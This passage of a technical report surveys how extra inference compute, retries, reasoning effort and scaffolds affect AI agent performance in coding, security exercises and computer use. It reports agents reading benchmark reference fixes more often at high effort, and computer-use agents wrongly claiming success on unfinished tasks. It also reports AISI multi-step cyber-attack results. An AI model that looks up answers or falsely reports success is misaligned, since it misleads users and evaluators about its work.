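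Neither method can undo a sent email, a payment, a public post or the deletion of the only copy of a file. Attacks on real networks are also harder to repeat than exercises, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and change the odds of the next one. A user can sometimes rehearse on a copy and carry out only the chosen plan, but this doesn't work when the outcome depends on how other people respond. For example, if an agent offers a customer the wrong refund, the customer will already have read that offer when the agent tries again.

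## Longer runs and longer reasoning

A retry discards the work of the previous attempt. A user can instead use the same compute to extend one attempt, letting the agent reason more before each action or take more actions. This avoids having to choose among attempts, but the agent must notice and recover from its own mistakes.

### How a single run uses its budget

Each extra step makes the model read more tokens than the last, because the scaffold sends the whole record back every time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model has read 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total after n steps, which is about 5 million after 100 steps and 20 million after 200. At 200 steps the record fills a 200,000-token window and the run has to stop.

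Context compaction lets the run continue by replacing the earlier steps with a summary. Suppose the scaffold in this example does so at 130,000 tokens, and the summary is 10,000 tokens long. Each further 120 steps then uses about 8.5 million tokens, so a budget of 50 million tokens lasts for about 700 steps. Over a run that long, the scaffold summarizes its earlier summaries several times and can lose more detail each time.

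Reasoning and actions can partly replace each other. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning-effort setting. The model averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. Turning reasoning off to save machine-hours can therefore end up using more of them.

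### What larger budgets added for closed models

Much of the evidence on long runs comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Claude and GPT models unusually large token budgets on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results from two security benchmarks, for a total of 12 models, all closed.

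In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple scaffold, which compacted the record when it reached 130,000 tokens. Each model made ten runs per task and could submit any number of answers. In five runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table averages scores over the models and both kinds of run, and compares results at the full budget with those at the largest budget that other evaluators typically use.

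| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

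The coding gains are small partly because evaluators already allow long runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two coding benchmarks, but this is for an increase from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Raising a tight token limit can therefore help a lot, but users who already allow 10 million tokens should expect little further gain on tasks like these.

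The scoring method makes long runs look better than they would be in practice, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The score could never fall as the budget grew. It also included gains from retrying within a run. Submissions after the first added 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. When they counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

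In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), five models ran without this protection and had to keep working until they had used up a set budget. Their accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because they abandoned answers that had been correct at a smaller budget. Few users would force an agent to continue like this, but the result shows that a larger budget needs a good stopping rule.

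Larger budgets helped more on security exercises. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular tested models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so each further point took more tokens than the last. Runs with the 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average. The newer models gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones. AISI could not say exactly how much of this difference was due to the models rather than the scaffolds, but the scaffolds were of the same type.

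AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, in two exercises on simulated networks, one with 32 steps and the other with seven. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased progress by up to 59%, with no plateau.

The 59% appears to be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and The Decoder reports an average of 16 with 100 million. At the larger budget, the newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a further gain of similar size. On the seven-step exercise, the best models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

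These results give little evidence about how weak models use very large budgets. In a later AISI comparison on the 32-step exercise, the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, never ran beyond 10 million tokens. Four of the other models had only about five runs each at the larger budget.

### Why more computing could widen the gap

AISI argues that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. It measures this with the 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. On its security tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

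The frontier's lead here grew from about 1.3 to 10 hours, but as a ratio it grew only from 3 to 3.5. Across models released over the past year, however, AISI found that the frontier's horizon grew about 60% faster from model to model, on a logarithmic scale, at the larger budget. That suggests a real widening, since the trend would be the same at both budgets if the ratio between models stayed constant.

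One explanation for the widening gap is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. A small token budget therefore stops a strong model partway through long tasks that a weak model might not finish even with a larger budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks. The gap can widen because the stronger model takes on larger tasks, even if the weaker model gains just as much on the tasks that both can do.

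McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in that part of the analysis and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving up to larger budgets.

If open-weight models behave like older closed ones, giving both open-weight and closed models more tokens would help the closed models more. But a model can be weaker because it lacks skill or because it fails to sustain a long plan, and these two weaknesses have different effects.

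In an invented example, an agent has a chance s of solving the task at each step, and a chance d of making an error from which it never recovers. The chance that it solves the task within n steps is

s / (s + d) × (1 − (1 − s − d)^n).

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second determines how quickly the agent approaches it.

| Agent | s | d | Within 30 steps | Within 300 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
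|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 0.2% | 25% | 81% | 83% |
| Slow | 0.3% | 0.06% | 9% | 55% | 81% |
| Error-prone | 1% | 2% | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The slow agent nearly catches up with the strong one in a long enough run. The error-prone agent is almost as good as the strong one in short runs, but it soon stops improving because its errors have usually ruined the run. A 30-step test would make the error-prone agent look better than the slow one, although the slow agent gains far more from a larger budget.

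The error-prone agent needs fresh starts instead. Ten runs of 30 steps, with a perfect check on the results, would raise its success rate to 89%, compared with 33% for one run of 300. The slow agent would reach 59% instead of 55%. The example favours short runs because it ignores the steps real agents spend reading the code before they can solve anything. It also leaves out tasks that an agent can never solve, where neither method helps.

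### How long open-weight agents keep improving

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to work as a coding agent, then varied how many turns it could take on SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose substantially as the limit increased from 25 turns to 150, reaching 61.4% at 150 turns. Most of the gain came before 125 turns, after which the score began to level off.

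This plateau could come from the setup as well as the model. Song and colleagues kept the context window at 128,000 tokens, so longer runs had less room left in it. They also removed examples of more than 100 turns from the first stage of training and capped runs at 150 turns in the second. A model with little training on longer runs may not use the extra turns well. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would perform with compaction and a limit of 500 turns.

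Some failures had nothing to do with coding skill. Early in the second stage of training, about 20% of runs reached a limit before the agent submitted anything. Song and colleagues tested the code from those runs and found that 24.3% had already fixed the bug. The agents had kept testing and revising, or had written tests so strict that their own correct fix failed. A scaffold can recover these cases with almost no extra compute by submitting the agent's current code when the run reaches its limit.

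An earlier paper, *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared a 32-billion-parameter model with much larger ones. After training to write out long reasoning at each stage of a repair, the model solved 37.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.8% after training on short reasoning. Searching over several candidates at each stage, with a budget of eight, raised the score to 46.0%.

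With the search, the small model scored above the open-weight DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 41.2%, and level with OpenAI's o1 (45.6%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.2%). It was behind all three before the search, which the larger models do not seem to have had. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 62.3% in its developer's own scaffold.

Extra search did not help with the hardest problems either. In Ma and colleagues' sample of 100 tasks, a larger search budget raised scores in the four easier groups but slightly lowered them in the hardest. This looks more like a lack of skill than a failure to sustain a plan, because the search dropped weak candidates at each stage and did not depend on one long run. However, the hardest group must have been small, so the slight drop could be due to chance.

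*LightThinker++* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested an agent that manages its own memory, which should prevent a long record from confusing it. The agent improved mostly between 10 and 60 rounds, then levelled off. The paper attributes the plateau to limits in the model's reasoning ability, since more context no longer helped.

Other results do not fit the claim that weaker models stop gaining early. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four open-weight Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 27 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 50 million tokens to pack shapes as tightly as possible. The largest led at every budget but levelled off first. The smaller ones took longer to improve, and the best scores for all four were between 0.67 and 0.71.

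However, the smaller models were less consistent. The spread among the best scores of the five runs was 0.184 for the smallest model and 0.024 for the largest, so a user of the smallest model would need several long runs to be fairly sure of a good result. The test was also a single puzzle with an automatic score, which lets an agent keep its best answer and go on improving it, and coding tasks rarely give such clear feedback.

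*LARK* (2026) tested whether models could prove that programs for graphics chips were correct, using the proof-checking language Lean. The table shows results for three open-weight models on the easier set of 24 programs.

| Model | Programs proved | Input tokens per program | Input tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19 | 369 million | 466 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 13 | 1,175 million | 2,170 million |
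| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 404 million | 1,617 million |

GLM 5.3 Flash used about three times as many tokens per program as GLM 5.3 but proved fewer programs. It used its whole token budget in 7 of its 11 failures, so a larger budget might have produced a few more proofs, though each would have taken many tokens. DeepSeek's model used about as many tokens per program as GLM 5.3 and proved less than a third as many programs, so a token limit does not explain most of the gap between them. The closed model Claude Opus 5.5 proved every program in a harder set, using less than a third as many tokens per program as GLM 5.3.

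AISI estimates that models became better at using large budgets in about November 2025. If leading open-weight models trail closed ones by two to six months, as Raschka estimates, the current ones should be well past the level closed models had reached by then. This assumes that their ability to sustain a long run has kept pace with their benchmark scores, which is far from certain. Smaller models that fit on one graphics card may still behave like closed models from before that date.

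### Reasoning effort in open-weight agents

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K3 at several effort levels on four agent benchmarks. Its average success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. The maximum setting used even more tokens without a measurable gain, and 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

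Sun, Kwon and colleagues compared four open-weight models with four closed ones. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the lowest and highest settings they tested with reasoning on. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks come from a corrected version of the benchmark that hides the original fixes.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, lowest | Highest | SWE-Bench Pro, lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 77.5% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
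| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.9% | 71.9% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 56.2% | 69.7% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Inkling (open) | 31.5% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4% | 70.8% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 50.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the closed models gained an average of 13.5 points and the open-weight ones about 4. But on SWE-Bench Pro, the closed models gained about 3 points and the open-weight ones 13. Together, these results do not show that either group benefits more from longer reasoning.

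The individual figures are also uncertain. Each model tried each task once per setting, and there were only 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so Kimi K3's gain of 16 points amounts to seven tasks. The effort settings are not equivalent across models either, since GLM-5.2's lowest is called "high". Sun, Kwon and colleagues extended the Terminal-Bench time limits by a factor of three to nine for the open-weight models, but slow servers could still have lowered these models' scores at high effort.

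The correction to SWE-Bench Pro matters because agents looked up the answers more often when reasoning at higher effort. In the original version, GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. At the highest effort, it solved 77.3% of the original tasks and 59.1% of the corrected ones.

A user who can reliably check results can run every task at the lowest effort setting and repeat only the failed ones at the highest. Sun, Kwon and colleagues estimated that, with this approach, Kimi K3 would solve 84.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 73.0% at maximum effort, and cost 30.5% less. DeepSeek V4 Flash would also solve more tasks, but cost 88.3% more. Part of the gain comes from giving failed tasks a second attempt.

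How much a model reasons depends on the scaffold as well as the effort setting. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could write more than four times as much reasoning in one scaffold as in another at the same setting. Much of this reasoning was unnecessary. When they deleted repetition and padding during runs, which removed 41% of the reasoning, the model solved 89.5% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 89.0% when nothing was deleted. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the score to 73.0%. Their method needs another model to find the padding, so it does not yet save much computing, but the result suggests that a model trained to reason more concisely could do as well.

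### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of dividing the full token budget among ten runs. On Terminal-Bench, 72.0% of tasks would be solved by at least one of the ten, compared with 65.7% for a single long run. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 70.1% and 67.3%. A single run did better until the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

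These figures assume that the user can always recognise a correct run. With an ordinary verifier, a gain of three points on SWE-Bench Pro could easily disappear. Older models tended to benefit more from splitting the budget across several runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a split budget on Terminal-Bench. This pattern would fit older models ruining long runs more often, but it rests on only six models.

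Whether one long run works better than several short ones also depends on the task. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents tried to speed up the software that runs AI models. With equal GPU time, one long run beat the best of several short ones in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. For small, separate pieces of code, four short runs did about as well as one long run. Both models tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are closed and very strong, so weaker models might do better with short runs.

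*Infrathon* also tracked the ranking of six models over time. The ranking did not change after half the time budget, so weaker models did not overtake stronger ones when both had the extra time.

A private user can use the cost per success to help set the limit. Irregular proposed this measure, which divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. It is high when the limit is too short for the agent to finish anything, and AISI and Irregular found that it rises again when failed runs continue for too long.

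The invented example shows how much the best limit can vary between agents. If the user cannot tell that a run has gone wrong, raising the limit from 30 steps to 300 multiplies the steps used per success by about 1.4 for the strong agent and by nearly 5 for the error-prone one. A user can find a suitable limit by letting an agent run for a long time on a few tasks with known answers and noting the step at which it solves each one.

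## Computer-use agents built on open-weight models

Many desktop programs have no text interface, so an agent has to operate them through the screen, as a person does. The loop is the same as a command-line agent's, except that the model receives a screenshot instead of text output. The model chooses an action, such as clicking "Save", and works out the button's position in pixels. The scaffold performs the click or keystroke, waits for the program to respond, and takes a new screenshot.

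Computer use is harder for a scaffold to improve than coding. A model can misread the screenshot or miss a button by a few pixels, and a missed click usually produces no error message. The screen can also hide relevant information. For example, a spreadsheet cell looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026, *StateAct*). Images use many tokens, so keeping a long history takes a lot of compute. Few desktop tasks come with tests, and a second attempt on the same desktop starts from whatever the first one left behind, such as a half-edited document.

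### More steps and more history for local agents

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) measured how much extra inference-time compute helps agents that run on a single data-centre graphics card. They tested four open-weight models on 361 OSWorld tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B are general models that can read images, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B are specialised for operating screens. The agents received only screenshots, not a list of the buttons and fields on the screen.

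In the simpler of Lee and Choi's two designs, one model does everything. They varied how many earlier screenshots it saw alongside the current one. The last column gives the calculated total number of images the model reads over a 15-step run.

| Earlier screenshots | Tasks solved | Images read over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 18% | 15 |
| 1 | over 25% | 29 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 65 |
| 8 | 27.2% | 99 |

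Adding one earlier screenshot helps more than adding further ones, because without it the agent can't tell whether its last click changed anything. In one run without history, the agent kept clicking the same menu items, but with four earlier screenshots it finished the task. Agents with more history also needed fewer steps, which offset some of the extra processing. Eight screenshots did slightly worse than four, though the difference could be chance.

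Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 and then 100 made little difference for most of the models. The Qwen models improved somewhat up to 50 steps and hardly at all after that, while token use kept rising.

The types of failure help explain this. When Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was given more steps or more history, fewer runs hit the step limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly reporting success. The extra steps mostly turned unfinished runs into wrong ones. That can be worse for a user, since a run that hits its limit at least shows that something went wrong.

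XLANG Lab, which helped develop OpenCUA, says its models benefit significantly from more inference-time compute. The official OSWorld-Verified results, which Yutori reproduces, partly support both views. All the models in the table worked from the screen alone.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (open) | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B (open) | 24.3% | 28.2% | 26.6% |
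| OpenCUA-32B (open) | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B (open) | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

The larger OpenCUA models gained 5 to 6 points from the extra steps, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained 2 to 3. But closed models with similar scores at 15 steps gained two to four times as many points. So a low score at 15 steps doesn't by itself explain why the open-weight models gained so little.

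These models are all from 2025, and newer, larger open-weight models make better use of long runs. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Kimi K2.6's partial score rose from 7.1% with 150 steps to 14.4% with 300 and 22.1% with 500, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and 49.1% with the same numbers of steps. Kimi gained fewer points, but its score roughly tripled and was still rising at 500 steps.

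### One model to plan and another to aim

Choosing an action and finding its target are different skills, so some scaffolds assign them to different models. A planner uses the screenshot to write an instruction such as "click the Save button in the toolbar". A locator, often a much smaller model trained on screenshots, then returns the target's coordinates, a task known as "grounding".

Pairing a planner with a separate locator can help a great deal when the planner reasons well but is bad at finding where to click. OpenAI's o3 solved 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks on its own in 100 steps, and 51.0% with a small locator called Jedi-7B. *Agent S2* (2025) combined a planner with several locators. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 58.1% more tasks in 15 steps than the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Anthropic's own agent, and 29.6% more in 50 steps.

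Lee and Choi's other design divided the work between local models. A Qwen model wrote one or more candidate plans and picked the best, and a 7-billion-parameter locator called GTA1 turned that plan into a click. The design solved fewer tasks than the same Qwen model working alone, regardless of history length, and used far more tokens. Some plans may have been incomplete or a poor match for the screen. In other cases, the planner omitted a required field or wrote the action in the wrong format, so the next stage could not read it.

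Writing four plans instead of one recovered only some of the loss. Part of that improvement came from letting the agent skip a badly formatted plan. A locator can correct misplaced clicks, but poor planning seems to have limited these small models more.

A separate planning layer can lower the scores of strong models too. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) removed the planning layer from Agent S2, and GPT-5's score on OSWorld rose from 48.8% to 57.9% with 44% fewer model calls. Also letting the agent run code raised the score to 62.6%. They called the new scaffold Agent S3.

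Locators also seem to matter less as models improve. Kimi K2.6 scores 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified without one. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) still uses one with Claude Opus 4.5, but replacing it with a different locator raised the score only from 74.9% to 76.3%.

### Comparing attempts by what changed on screen

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had Agent S3 attempt each task several times and submit one of the results. A judge model has trouble comparing such attempts directly, because each can contain dozens of screenshots, most of them irrelevant to whether the task succeeded. Their method, originally named "behavior best-of-N" and later Behavior Judge, reduces each attempt to a list of changes:

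1. For every action, a model receives the screenshots from before and after it. For mouse actions, the scaffold marks the position of the pointer and adds an enlarged view of that area.
2. The model writes a short statement of what changed, for example that a dialog box opened.
3. A judge reads the statements for all the attempts, along with the first and last screenshot of each, and picks one attempt.

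With ten attempts, GPT-5's score rose from 62.6% to 69.9% and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Five attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, about the same as the benchmark's human score.

Both the descriptions and the direct comparison improved the result. It fell from 60.2% to 56.0% when the judge saw only a selection of screenshots from GPT-5 Mini's attempts. A judge that scored each attempt separately reached only 50.4%, hardly better than a single attempt.

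On 159 tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures. The judge picked a successful attempt 78.4% of the time. The published scores imply that a random pick would succeed about 62% of the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected the judge's 35 apparent mistakes and found only 12 real ones, because OSWorld's grading scripts can reject valid solutions. Eight of the 12 came from misread screens, including a missed minus sign in a colour setting of −17. In the other four, the agent failed to notice changes it had made through code. Sometimes it overwrote them by clicking, and the judge preferred these busier-looking runs.

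They also tested the open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the table, Qwen makes all ten attempts, and only the models that describe and judge them vary.

| Describes the changes | Picks the attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, average attempt | No selection, average attempt | 33.3% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 44.7% |
| Qwen | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

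Qwen gains 7.6 points when it judges its own attempts, and the user can keep every screenshot on their own machine. Using GPT-5 as the judge more than doubles that gain but requires sending records of the desktop to OpenAI. Even then, Qwen scores well below a single attempt by GPT-5.

Most of the improvement came from a better judge rather than better descriptions. Picking the attempt takes one model call per task, so a user could use a larger open-weight model for that step alone, though Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not test this.

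The attempts also have to start from identical states. A user can copy a virtual machine, but the copies may share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart, so one attempt can interfere with another. When the total number of steps was small, a single attempt did better than several, because dividing the steps left each attempt too short to finish.

### Ways around the screen

An agent that can run code can do some of its work without clicking through the screen. In StateAct, the main agent works on files and application data through code, and passes a subtask to a screen-operating helper only when it finds no other way. It used the helper on 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of the tasks this way, compared with 20.6% in the benchmark's own setup, and the cost fell from about $72 to $7.80 per task. With only a command line, however, the agent's partial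 score was 45.9%, compared with 54.8% for the screen-based setup, so it still needed the screen for a few important steps.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the accessibility interface, which programs provide for screen readers and similar aids. It lists buttons and fields by name, so the agent can press "Save" without finding it in a screenshot. Some programs list only part of what they display, and then the agent has to fall back on screenshots. On the original OSWorld, four closed models scored 2.9 to 12.9 points higher with the paper's interface than with CUA Driver, an open-source alternative that offers the same routes, and cost 8% to 55% less.

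Written instructions for the interface also helped, cutting the share of GPT-5.4's screen and accessibility calls that failed because of malformed arguments from 17.4% to 1.4%. Similar instructions might reduce local models' formatting errors, although Lee and Choi's planner made such errors despite explicit instructions.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified in Huawei's openJiuwen scaffold and 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent. Both had a limit of 100 steps, but openJiuwen could run commands and look at the screen without using steps. Its developers wrote most of the rules in its prompt in response to failures they had observed, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. For example, one application guide defines "the current directory" as the one in the open terminal, which decided the outcome of one task.

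Han and colleagues use a scaffold designed to catch false reports of success. It first lists what the screen should show once the task is done. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate call to the same model checks the evidence. Without this check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 71.7% to 68.8%. Local models often report success too early, so they might gain more from the check, but a small model that misjudges its work as an agent may make the same mistake as a checker.

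StateAct's checker accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, even though it runs on Opus 4.8, a strong model, and inspects the saved files. It detected missing or unsaved work but rarely wrong values. A checker this lenient would add little to repeated attempts on such tasks.

All four of these scaffolds were tested with closed models, but open-weight models can use code too. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) added a command line and a file editor to Kimi-Agent, a scaffold for Moonshot's models, so that an agent can edit a file without opening an application. AutoGLM-OS, a 9-billion-parameter model that can act through code, scored 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified in September 2025, slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA, which worked from the screen alone. The two models were also trained differently, so the code actions may explain only part of the gap.

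### Scores in late 2026

On OSWorld-Verified, the best open-weight models are not far behind Claude Fable 5, which scores 86.0%. Holo3-35B-A3B, which the company H built for computer use, scores 80.4%, MiniMax M3 scores 75.2%, and Kimi K2.6 scores 73.1%. All four models work from the screen alone.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, but this may not be an open-weight result. According to the leaderboard site Steel, Alibaba tested a version that can see images, while the related weights it published handle only text.

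The gap is wider on OSWorld 2.0. A dash means that no figure for full completion is available.

| Model | Scaffold | Partial score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Hybrid Computer Use in Codex | 72.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hybrid Computer Use in Claude Code | 72.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA Driver in Codex | 68.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard computer-use loop | 68.3% | 31.4% |
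| Claude Opus 4.8 | StateAct | 61.6% | 26.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Standard computer-use loop | 58.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's tool, several actions per step | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's tool, one action per step | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | Mouse and keyboard code, one action per step | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | Mouse and keyboard code, one action per step | 22.1% | 4.6% |

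The first four rows use a revised version of the benchmark from August, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Moonshot AI reported Kimi K3's score itself, and Wang and colleagues note that the number of tasks used is unspecified. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score on Yutori's list, 77.9%, with no scaffold named.

Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score almost the same on OSWorld-Verified (73.1% and 72.1%), but Sonnet's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is nearly twice Kimi's. Sonnet had its developer's own tool, which may have helped, but both models could take only one action per step. Short tasks can therefore make an open-weight model look closer to a closed one than it is on long tasks.

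*OSWorld 2.0* found that MiniMax M3 alternated between code and clicking more than the closed models in the same analysis, and 45% of its runs earned no credit. A scaffold that picks one method early might help, but better models have made a much larger difference so far. Kimi K3 scored 36 points higher than Kimi K2.6, while the StateAct scaffold raised Opus 4.8's score by 7 points.

### Smaller gains than in coding for local models

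For a small model on private hardware, the measured gains are smaller in computer use than in coding. Qwen3-VL gained 7.6 points by making ten attempts and judging them itself, while Jain and colleagues' coding agent, which started at almost the same level, gained about 17 points from 26 attempts. About half of that larger gain depended on running tests, which few desktop tasks have. Longer runs also helped less in computer use. A 32-billion-parameter coding agent kept improving up to about 125 turns, while Lee and Choi's computer-use agents gained little after 15 to 50 steps.

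Large open-weight models could gain more from a better scaffold in computer use than in coding. A coding agent normally has a command line already, whereas many computer-use agents still work only through screenshots. Scaffolds that added code and better checks raised Claude's scores by 6 to 10 points, which is more than most swaps between working coding scaffolds achieve. It is unknown whether Kimi K3 would gain as much.

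A user with one graphics card will probably gain more by changing the model than by running more attempts. Holo3 is about the size of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and in a single attempt it scores nearly twice what Qwen reached with ten. Holo3 may be less capable on long or unfamiliar tasks, though, and Yutori's OSWorld 2.0 list has no score for it.

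## How much deliberate effort can add after a model's training

A determined user can combine better tools, repeated attempts and longer runs, then keep adjusting the setup after seeing where the agent fails. The gain from this elicitation depends on the people doing it as well as on the model, so a published score may understate what someone else could get from the same weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't take the weights back if a user later finds a much better setup.

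### What engineers added to GPT-4

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, tried to measure this in 2024. It ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service or answering a hard science question. METR first compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and act as an assistant, using the same simple scaffold for both. It then kept the most recent version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold.

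| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 after post-training, simple scaffold | 30% |
| GPT-4 after post-training, METR's best scaffold | 38% |

METR's best scaffold added tools for editing files, browsing the web and structured reasoning. At every step, the model also proposed eight actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The combined gain was not statistically significant. Each of the last two scores has an error range of about 6 points either way. If those errors are independent, the data are consistent with a true gain of about zero to 16 points.

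OpenAI's post-training, by contrast, improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. Developers of open-weight models usually publish post-trained weights, so users get this larger gain when they download the model.

Effort can also be wasted. AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, both built with popular open frameworks, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold when running the same model. The LangChain agent did worse even after METR gave it the command-line tools from METR's scaffold.

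The numbers could be too high or too low. METR chose tasks that its agents had some chance of solving, which exaggerates the differences between them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, so 5% may be too low. But METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed one basic kind of training. Someone with the weights can retrain a model any way they like, and might gain more than 8 points.

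### Native scaffolds against generic ones

Developers now do much of this work themselves by building native scaffolds and training their models to use them. In February 2026, METR checked whether its own generic scaffolds made models look weaker than they are. It compared time horizons, the measure AISI uses for its security tasks.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where some copies of the model give advice or propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the tasks (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may be slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

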